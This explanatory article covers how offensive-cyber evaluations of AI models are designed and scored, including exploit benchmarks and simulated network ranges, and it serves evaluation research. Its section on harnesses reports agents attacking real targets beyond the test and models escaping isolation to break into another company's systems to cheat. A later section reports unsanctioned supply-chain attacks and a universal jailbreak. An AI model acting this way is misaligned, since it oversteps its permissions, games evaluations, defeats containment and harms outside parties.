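# Testing AI models for offensive cyber capability: how the tests are built, what their difficulty means, and who has reason to change them

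## What is a test of AI hacking ability, and why are such tests run?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Testers set up a target system, give the model software tools and a goal, and record how far it gets without human help. Most of the models are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In these tests they work as agents, which means that a program runs the model in a loop so that it can issue a command, read the output and choose the next command.

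Testing AI models for hacking ability is a recent practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of the most advanced models since 2023. It started with questions typed into a chat window, moved on to hacking puzzles, and now builds simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

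### Flaws, exploits and the skills around them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how its owner has configured it, that would let someone do something the system should forbid. An *exploit* is a working use of such a flaw to gain unauthorized access or control. Someone can find a vulnerability without being able to exploit it.

Models differ a good deal in how far they get from triggering a flaw to taking full control. ExploitBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) built from 41 real flaws in the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Its makers tested nine models, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Most could write an input that crashed the component, which proves that the flaw exists. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went on to take full control, which it did for 18 of the 41 flaws.

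Security researchers also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A *known flaw* has already been disclosed to the public, usually together with a patch, the update that repairs it. Known flaws stay useful to attackers because many owners are slow to install patches, and a model that can exploit only known flaws mainly threatens those owners. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that neither the software's maintainers nor the public know about, so no patch exists. A model that finds zero-days also threatens owners who update promptly.

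Breaking in takes more than exploits. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, lists a wider set of skills in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*: gathering information about a target, building tools, using existing tools, staying hidden, and gaining entry by tricking people or exploiting software. The company measures practical skill rather than knowledge, because a model may be able to explain an attack that it could not carry out. No single test covers all of these skills, and a model that scores high on one may not do well on the others.

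### The five parts of an evaluation

Yan divides a cyber evaluation into a target, the information the model receives, its tools, and a grader. The limit on effort is worth counting as a fifth part, because results vary with it. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview illustrates all five.

The target is the system under attack. The smallest targets are *capture-the-flag tasks*, self-contained hacking puzzles that the model solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. The largest are *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which the model must chain many steps to reach a goal. AISI used both. Its range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The range did not test staying hidden, one of the skills on Irregular's list, because it had no active defenders and did not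 penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

Tests also differ in the information and access that the model has at the start. AISI placed Mythos Preview inside the network, so the test didn't cover breaking in from the internet. When a test involves software flaws, the testers decide how much to tell the model about them. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in open-source software, has four settings. In the one with the least information, the model gets only the code, much as someone hunting for a zero-day would. In the one with the most, it also gets a description of the flaw, a record of the crash that the flaw causes, and the patch.

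The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and it can greatly affect the model's performance. Yan reports an experiment on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical assets in 3 networks with an earlier harness and in 37 with a new one called Incalmo. Incalmo let the model plan in broad steps and left the detailed commands to specialised helper programs.

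Allowing internet access is another choice in designing the harness, and it carries its own risks. AISI used to give models access during some cyber tests, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside the exercise. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. In a worse case in July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

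The budget limits how long the model may try. Testers set it in hours, number of attempts, or *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A *token budget* roughly measures the computing spent. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and made ten attempts. Mythos Preview was still making progress when the tokens ran out, so its result is best read as a minimum for what it could do. Extra budget helps some models more than others. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos exploited 157 within two hours and 204 when the testers allowed six. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after the first half hour, so a longer limit widens the measured gap between the two models.

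The last part of a test is its scoring rule. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished and averaged 16 steps. If only full completions count, Mythos Preview scores 30% and Opus 4.6 scores 0%, but if each step counts, the same runs score 69% and 50%.

Most graders check only the outcome, because there may be many ways into a system and nobody can list them all beforehand. A model can therefore pass by taking a shortcut. ExploitGym's developers had two other AI models read the records of each run to confirm that the model under test had used the intended flaw. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) objects to pass-or-fail scoring more generally, arguing that it cannot separate real ability from adaptation to a particular test.

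### Ability, willingness and help to human attackers

People who discuss these results often run together three different questions. What can the model do with its safeguards off? What will it do with them on? And how much does it help a human attacker? (*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do.)

AISI's range tests measure ability. For its December test, on a network called Zero Energy, the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public products. A model that refuses a task scores the same as a model that cannot do it, so testers who want to measure ability have to remove the refusals. In practice, some refusals remain. ExploitGym's makers ran their tests under special access programmes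 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and models still declined some tasks because of their ordinary training.

To measure a model's willingness to help with hacking, testers leave the safeguards on and try to get harmful help anyway. A *jailbreak* is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past the safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is both more able and more likely to refuse, so ability and willingness need separate scores. A model with a high refusal rate can still be misused, because a determined attacker needs only one method that works. The Decoder reported that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a single jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

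A model may also attack targets nobody asked it to attack. AISI tested for this in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It gave the model a cyber evaluation, simulated the entire environment with other language models, and watched for attacks on targets outside the task. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A range score doesn't measure this behavior, because on a range the testers tell the model to attack.

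Testing how much a model helps human attackers means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that tests should make this comparison separately for novices, experts, organisations and states, because each starts with different skills and resources. The trials it cites come from biology, and they show that the result depends heavily on which outcome is measured. In one, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. In another, 153 participants did laboratory work, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage task. For cybersecurity, CSIS relies instead on what models have done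 by themselves.

The questions are connected. If a model can take over a network unaided, it can presumably do a great deal for a novice who has access to that network and a way round the safeguards. How much it would add to a skilled government team is far less clear. A launch without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of what a model can do without safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that sceptics think the alarm about Mythos Preview may have been exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 roughly matches it on several cyber benchmarks and its launch brought no catastrophe. These sceptics are confusing capability with damage. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and real damage also depends on who the attackers and their targets are.

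### Who runs the tests, and for what purpose

Developers test their own models, usually before release. Government institutes test models from many developers. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Commercial firms such as Irregular evaluate models as a business. Academics mostly build benchmarks that others can use. Of the 81 research papers that He and colleagues counted on AI systems for breaking into computers, 19 were mainly benchmarks. The groups also work together. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built Zero Energy with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

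Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had therefore tightened its protections against misuse.

Governments are more interested in the trend. AISI grades its tasks by the skill and experience a human would need. Models completed 9% of its apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and AISI put the figure at 50% for models released up to October 2025. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that two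 later models performed well above even the faster trend.

Tests also let evaluators compare models from different developers and countries. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and compared its ExploitBench results with those of other models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Another use of tests is to warn defenders. Following its April results, AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. After Zero Energy, the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

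These uses require different test conditions. A test that informs a release decision should measure the most a model can do, which favours a generous budget and the best available harness. A test that tracks progress has to keep its conditions the same for years. Defenders want to know how models perform against networks like their own, which have alarms and people watching them.

### One model, many scores

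For these reasons, a score is hard to interpret by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on tasks the firm had labelled Easy, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite, so it did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate barely changed across the first three levels, at 14%, 15% and 17%. OpenAI's own figures for Astra, reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, vary about as widely as Irregular's. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

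Each of these numbers describes Astra together with a particular target, starting point, harness, budget and scoring rule, so none of them is the model's true ability. People chose all of those conditions. They also chose the difficulty, often before they could know what the next model could do. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

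## How are tests built from puzzles and known software flaws?

A simulated network like Zero Energy takes months to build. Most tests of hacking ability are much smaller. They give the model one target and one goal, and a program checks the result. Test builders usually take puzzles from hacking competitions or flaws from public records rather than inventing tasks, because someone has already solved the puzzle or found the flaw, and they can use that work to check the model's answer. Between 2024 and 2026, the usual goal moved from solving a puzzle to crashing a real program, and then to taking control of one.

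### Competition puzzles

Early tests of AI agents reused capture-the-flag puzzles that organisers of hacking competitions had written for human teams. The first of these tests used puzzles meant for high-school and university students. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) instead used 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, forensics, the analysis of compiled programs and a few other fields.

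The model receives a short description of the goal, some files, and a command line on a Linux machine with security tools. Some puzzles also include a server to attack, which holds the real flag. To grade an attempt, a program only has to compare the string the model submits with the correct one. Cybench also includes a working solution for every puzzle, because many published puzzles are impossible to set up or solve.

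In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of eight models, solving 7 of 40 puzzles (17.5%). No model solved, without help, any puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Because most models failed most puzzles, a pass-or-fail score gave little information about them, so the researchers broke each puzzle into steps and asked the model a question at each one, such as which file contains the flaw. Partial credit changed the order of the models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the puzzles outright, but it answered 46.8% of the step questions, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43.9%. The step questions also act as hints, though, so the two scores don't measure quite the same task.

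Cybench is no longer useful for comparing the best models. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic ran, on the first attempt. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks.) The five cyber evaluations Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 did not include Cybench.

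Even a perfect score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can exploit flaws in real programs. A puzzle's author plants a flaw and makes sure it can be exploited, and most puzzles test a single skill on a small amount of code. Real programs are far larger, and a given flaw in them may not be exploitable.

### Crashing real programs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws in real software instead of puzzles. It draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random input to open-source programs, saves the inputs that crash them, and later checks whether the maintainers have fixed each flaw. Those records contain nearly everything a test needs, so a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, could assemble 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. The largest comparable test at the time had 200 tasks. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work.

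In the main version, the model receives the program's code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must write an input that triggers the flaw. The median program has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines, so much of the work is finding the flawed code and understanding how input reaches it.

The grader runs the model's input on two versions of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. To pass, the input must crash the old version but not the new one. This check takes few resources and needs no human or AI judge. If an input crashes both versions, the model has probably found some other flaw, but the grader records a failure. That happened 759 times in the first experiments. The researchers reviewed those cases and found nine zero-days and 18 flaws that the official fix had not fully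 repaired, so the grader had failed some of the results that a real attacker would value most.

In those experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score in the main comparison, 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when the researchers let it reason at length. A year later, most of the room for improvement had gone. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised for security work, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

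CyberGym covers flaws that make a C or C++ program read or write memory it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues chose this broad type because it makes up more than 70% of the severe flaws in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and because standard tools detect it reliably. The test doesn't cover faulty permissions, weak cryptography, or most flaws in websites and phone apps. The more serious limit for judging danger is that it stops at the crash, while an attacker usually wants to read files or run programs. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), uses the same source and can build tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz's records, so new flaws can be added as they appear.

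### Flaws with a price

Many organisations pay *bug bounties* to outsiders who report flaws in their software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built the test *BountyBench* from 40 bounties, worth between $10 and $30,485 each, on 25 open-source systems. The bounties cover nine of the ten categories on a standard list of web-security risks, so they include many of the types of flaw that CyberGym leaves out. Andy Zhang of Stanford was the first author of both BountyBench and Cybench, which the British and American government institutes had by then used to test models before release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded both projects.

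Each bounty yields three tasks. In the detection task, the model receives the code, a running copy of the system and, where relevant, ordinary user accounts. It has to find a flaw and demonstrate it. In the exploitation task, it also receives the details of one flaw and has to use it to cause a specified outcome. In the patching task, it has to repair the flaw.

Detection is the hardest of these to grade, because the model may submit anything. The team therefore kept a separate copy of the system for each flaw, with that flaw repaired. If the model's exploit works on the original system but fails on one of the copies, that copy's repair identifies the flaw the model found. For example, one system let users delete other people's projects because the code never checked who owned them. An exploit of that flaw works on the original but fails on the copy with the check added. To pass, a patch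 must stop the team's own exploit and leave the system able to do its normal job.

The team tested eight agents and allowed each up to three attempts per task. The best detection rate was 12.5%, the best exploitation rate was 67.5%, and two agents patched 90% of the flaws. So in 2025, models were much better at exploiting or patching a flaw that someone had pointed out than at finding one.

The dollar values make the results vivid but add little precision. Three agents each detected two of the 40 flaws, yet they earned $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. With so few successes, one flaw with a large bounty can outweigh any difference in skill. Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents completed $69,508 worth of patching. That figure adds up the eight agents' totals, so it counts a flaw once for every agent that fixed it. A bounty is also what an organisation chose to pay for a report, which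 may differ greatly from the damage an attacker could have done. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this damage is harder to quantify.

Adding a system or a task took up to tens of hours of manual work, which explains why there are only 40 bounties. This work also limits the grader, which can detect only obvious damage, such as a server going down, and flaws that the team has already added. A model that found a subtle new flaw would probably get no credit for it.

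### From a flaw to a working exploit

By the spring of 2026 these tests were too easy for the strongest models. No public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits. Two harder tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, appeared within weeks.

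CyberGym requires the model to produce an input that triggers a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides that input and requires the model to turn it into a working exploit. The model also gets the source code, a description of the flaw, the compiled program and access to a separate machine running the target. The team can also provide the patch but withholds it by default.

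The 898 tasks fall into three domains. The largest, with 520 tasks, covers ordinary programs, such as software for video or encryption. Another 185 tasks involve V8, the component of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the remaining 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Many of the flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection. The team added others that people had found by means such as reading the code. These came without an input that triggers the flaw, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each and the researchers checked them by hand. The V8 flaws come from Chrome's public bug tracker. For the kernel, the team used reports from an automated testing service and submissions to a Google programme that collects working exploits. The team cut each exploit down to the part that triggers the flaw.

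The team returned to using flags to check success. Each target holds a freshly generated secret string in a place the model does not have permission to read. The model can get the string only by running code with privileges that the system should have denied. AI judges then check that the model used the flaw it was assigned.

For the first results, models had two hours and one attempt per task, with standard defences switched off. The table's first four columns of numbers count only exploits of the assigned flaw, and the last counts every captured flag.

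| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Flags captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

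Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as the strongest sign of advanced ability, because the kernel's behaviour is hard to predict and a failed attempt gives little feedback. The overall total depends mostly on ordinary programs, which make up 58% of the tasks.

The gap between models also depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview is 37 tasks ahead of GPT-5.5 when only the assigned flaw counts, and 16 ahead when every captured flag does. Models that strayed from the assigned flaw had usually noticed a more useful one nearby. Requiring the assigned flaw makes the comparison cleaner and suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. Counting every captured flag seems better for estimating the threat from an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw works.

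The stricter count depends on the AI judges, which the researchers checked against 58 runs labelled by human experts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. For most models the team used both judges and had people settle disagreements, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 it used only the Claude judge. If that judge made errors at the same rate there, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the difference would not change the ranking.

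AI developers had a considerable part in ExploitGym. The project came from three American universities (Berkeley, Arizona State and UC Santa Barbara) and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, but seven of the paper's 16 authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to a footnote, the academics developed the design and methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but the ExploitGym paper says that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. Neither source estimates how much the file helped.

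Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because the team did not have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all. All the models together, including some longer runs, solved 239 tasks, or 27%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4% by itself, in a run by OpenAI without the usual time limit. It is unclear how many of the remaining 57.6% of tasks can be solved. ExploitGym also leaves out Windows and phones, and it counts only full code execution, so a nearly complete exploit scores zero.

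A model can also score zero because it gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. Records of its runs show that it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish giving up early from failing at the last step.

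### A ladder in place of pass or fail

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is designed to measure how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in V8 with its standard defences left on. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use. Lee and Brumley are both at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company.

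The model receives the patch, the source code and a short description, but no input that triggers the flaw, which is nearly the reverse of what ExploitGym provides. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley prefer a turn limit to a time limit because a time limit penalises models whose providers have slow servers.

They divide exploitation into 16 achievements and group these into five levels. At the first level, the model's input reaches the faulty code. At the second, it triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable version of V8 misbehaves and the repaired one doesn't. At the third, the model gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw. At the fourth, it gets beyond the sandbox. At the fifth, it takes over the program's execution and finally runs code it chooses.

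A program grades every level, with no AI judge. For the upper levels, it sets challenges that only a working exploit could meet, such as reporting a random number stored in a part of memory that should be out of reach. It repeats each challenge three times with fresh values, and the model must succeed every time. The model may submit as often as it likes and keeps credit for each achievement, so it can develop the parts of an exploit separately before joining them.

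For each of six models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only full code execution, the final achievement.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
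| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results of a pass-or-fail test depend heavily on which column of this table is the pass mark. If it were the last column, Mythos Preview would score 18 and the other five models zero, so Haiku 4.5 would look as able as GPT-5.5. If triggering the flaw were enough, as in CyberGym, Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, and the two would look fairly similar. The ranking can also change, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5 but, unlike GPT-5.5, never got outside it.

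Reporting every level also shows where models stop. Of the eight then publicly available models in the full comparison, four could trigger flaws but rarely got further, and the other four often gained control inside the sandbox but almost never left it. This detail is useful to anyone watching for danger, because a test that reported only the top level would show almost all zeros and hide that several models were one step from a serious ability. The levels also show that the public models' progress depended heavily on which part of V8 contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview succeeded across different parts.

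Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stopped because they lacked ability, not turns, since many runs stalled with much of the turn budget unused. That seems right for the models they tested, but it may not hold for stronger ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% in runs that hit the limit less often, both on the version of the test that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws.

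The graders that provide this detail at the upper levels work only for V8, so covering another program would mean building new ones. The lowest levels are a weak measure of a model's skill, because the patch shows the model where the flaw is, and many patches come with a test that partly triggers it. The test covers only 41 flaws, which left little room for progress, and GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score within about four months. Lee and Brumley themselves consider ExploitGym's method better for measuring how many flaws a model can exploit in some way. Neither test shows whether an exploit would work on a stranger's computer, where the exact software version may be uncertain and security tools may be running.

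Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, as it did with ExploitGym, and gave the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The other models in the main comparison were available to anyone through their providers' ordinary paid services.

Results from a ladder are easy to misreport. Bugcrowd announced that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the paper, GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on at most two flaws. The claim probably comes from GPT-5.5 gaining control *inside* the sandbox on 22 of the 41 flaws when the harness gave it extra prompts.

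Averaging the levels brings back some of the original problem. Epoch AI charts the average share of the 16 achievements that each model reaches, so every achievement counts equally. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports averages of 9.90 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5 on the public leaderboard, less than a twofold difference. But across all the variants of the test, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

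## How are tests built from whole networks and real systems?

ExploitGym and ExploitBench specify which flaw the model should exploit. Someone attacking a company's network has to work out which machines matter, get into one, use what is there to reach the next, and change course when something fails. In AISI's view, even expert-level puzzles test these skills only in isolation, while a real attack can chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks. Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level puzzles 73% of the time but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

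Simple arithmetic helps to explain the gap. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model completes the whole chain only about 19% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 97% lifts that to 38%. At 95% per step, a model that can notice a failure and retry the step once finishes about 92% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes is an important one to test.

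Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests these skills with scenarios that have several phases. The firm maps each scenario as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible steps and what must be in place before each one. It reports that models often do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of its attempts at these scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 20 of the firm's 22 single tasks at least once. The gap between Astra's two results is smaller than it looks, because the first is an average over attempts and the second counts a task as solved after any one success.

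Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk from a model. This doesn't obviously follow, because a test that misses a model's failures to combine its skills should make the model look more capable than it is.

A cyber range requires the model to combine its skills on a working network. The builders set up computers, user accounts and services, connect them, and give the model a goal that it can reach only by going through several machines. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes one model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. On a range, leftover progress of that kind would inflate the next model's score, so the builders have to restore the network after every run.

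### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range of this type, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. The model starts without login credentials. According to The Decoder, it must find flaws, obtain credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI built in weaknesses that together form a route to the goal. This *planted route* lets the institute count the steps in the attack and estimate how long a human expert would need.

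Counting completed steps made the range useful long before any model could finish it. AISI has tested models from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, and plots the average number of steps each completed against the tokens it used. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from runs of up to 100 million tokens, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million. Since AISI found that models kept making progress with more tokens, the fairest comparison across generations is at 10 million tokens, where all the models have results.

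Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in results that AISI published in April 2026. GPT-5.5 followed, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder and 3 of 10 according to a later AISI post. The later post also raises the figure for Mythos Preview from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, which AISI attributes to testing a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in its development. The post gives no such explanation for GPT-5.5.

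The discrepancy matters little because ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The first set of results therefore doesn't show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was more likely to complete the range. Even the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck.

Results from a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to succeed. AISI concludes that its estimate of what the best models can do may change considerably without a new model release.

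The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows that one difficult step near the start of a long chain can hide what a model could have done later. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computing, so it never reached the industrial systems the range was meant to test. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems. A set of separate tasks would have avoided the problem, since failing one task doesn't stop a model from trying the next.

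### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

When builders plant a route through a range, they know that the range can be solved, and they can see how far along the route a model gets. But they have also deliberately left the network open to attack, which a company that takes security seriously tries to prevent. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

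For Zero Energy, AISI and its partners tried to build a secure network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and computers, for general business, network management and research. The network's protections include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious activity. The builders worked through the likely threats, and experts reviewed the design's security. This probably took much of the project's five months, since planting a weakness is far easier than building a network without any.

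The model started on a machine connected to the network, with a standard set of security tools but no login credentials and no internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. The testers gave it no other guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table gives medians for the runs that reached the goal.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
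|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. The results are far more consistent than those on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%.

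Both Astra models always succeeded, so their results differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other model and cost about 40% as much. Its typical run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones.

Many headlines instead cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, both roughly a third of the median. Some reports then compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, the time taken to build the test doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to pass it.

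How the models reached the goal may matter as much as how often they reached it. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen similar behavior on its earlier ranges. A route planted by a range's builders gives a model less reason to work this way, because the builders may have chosen weaknesses that existing tools can already exploit. The change therefore probably reflects both better models and a more demanding range.

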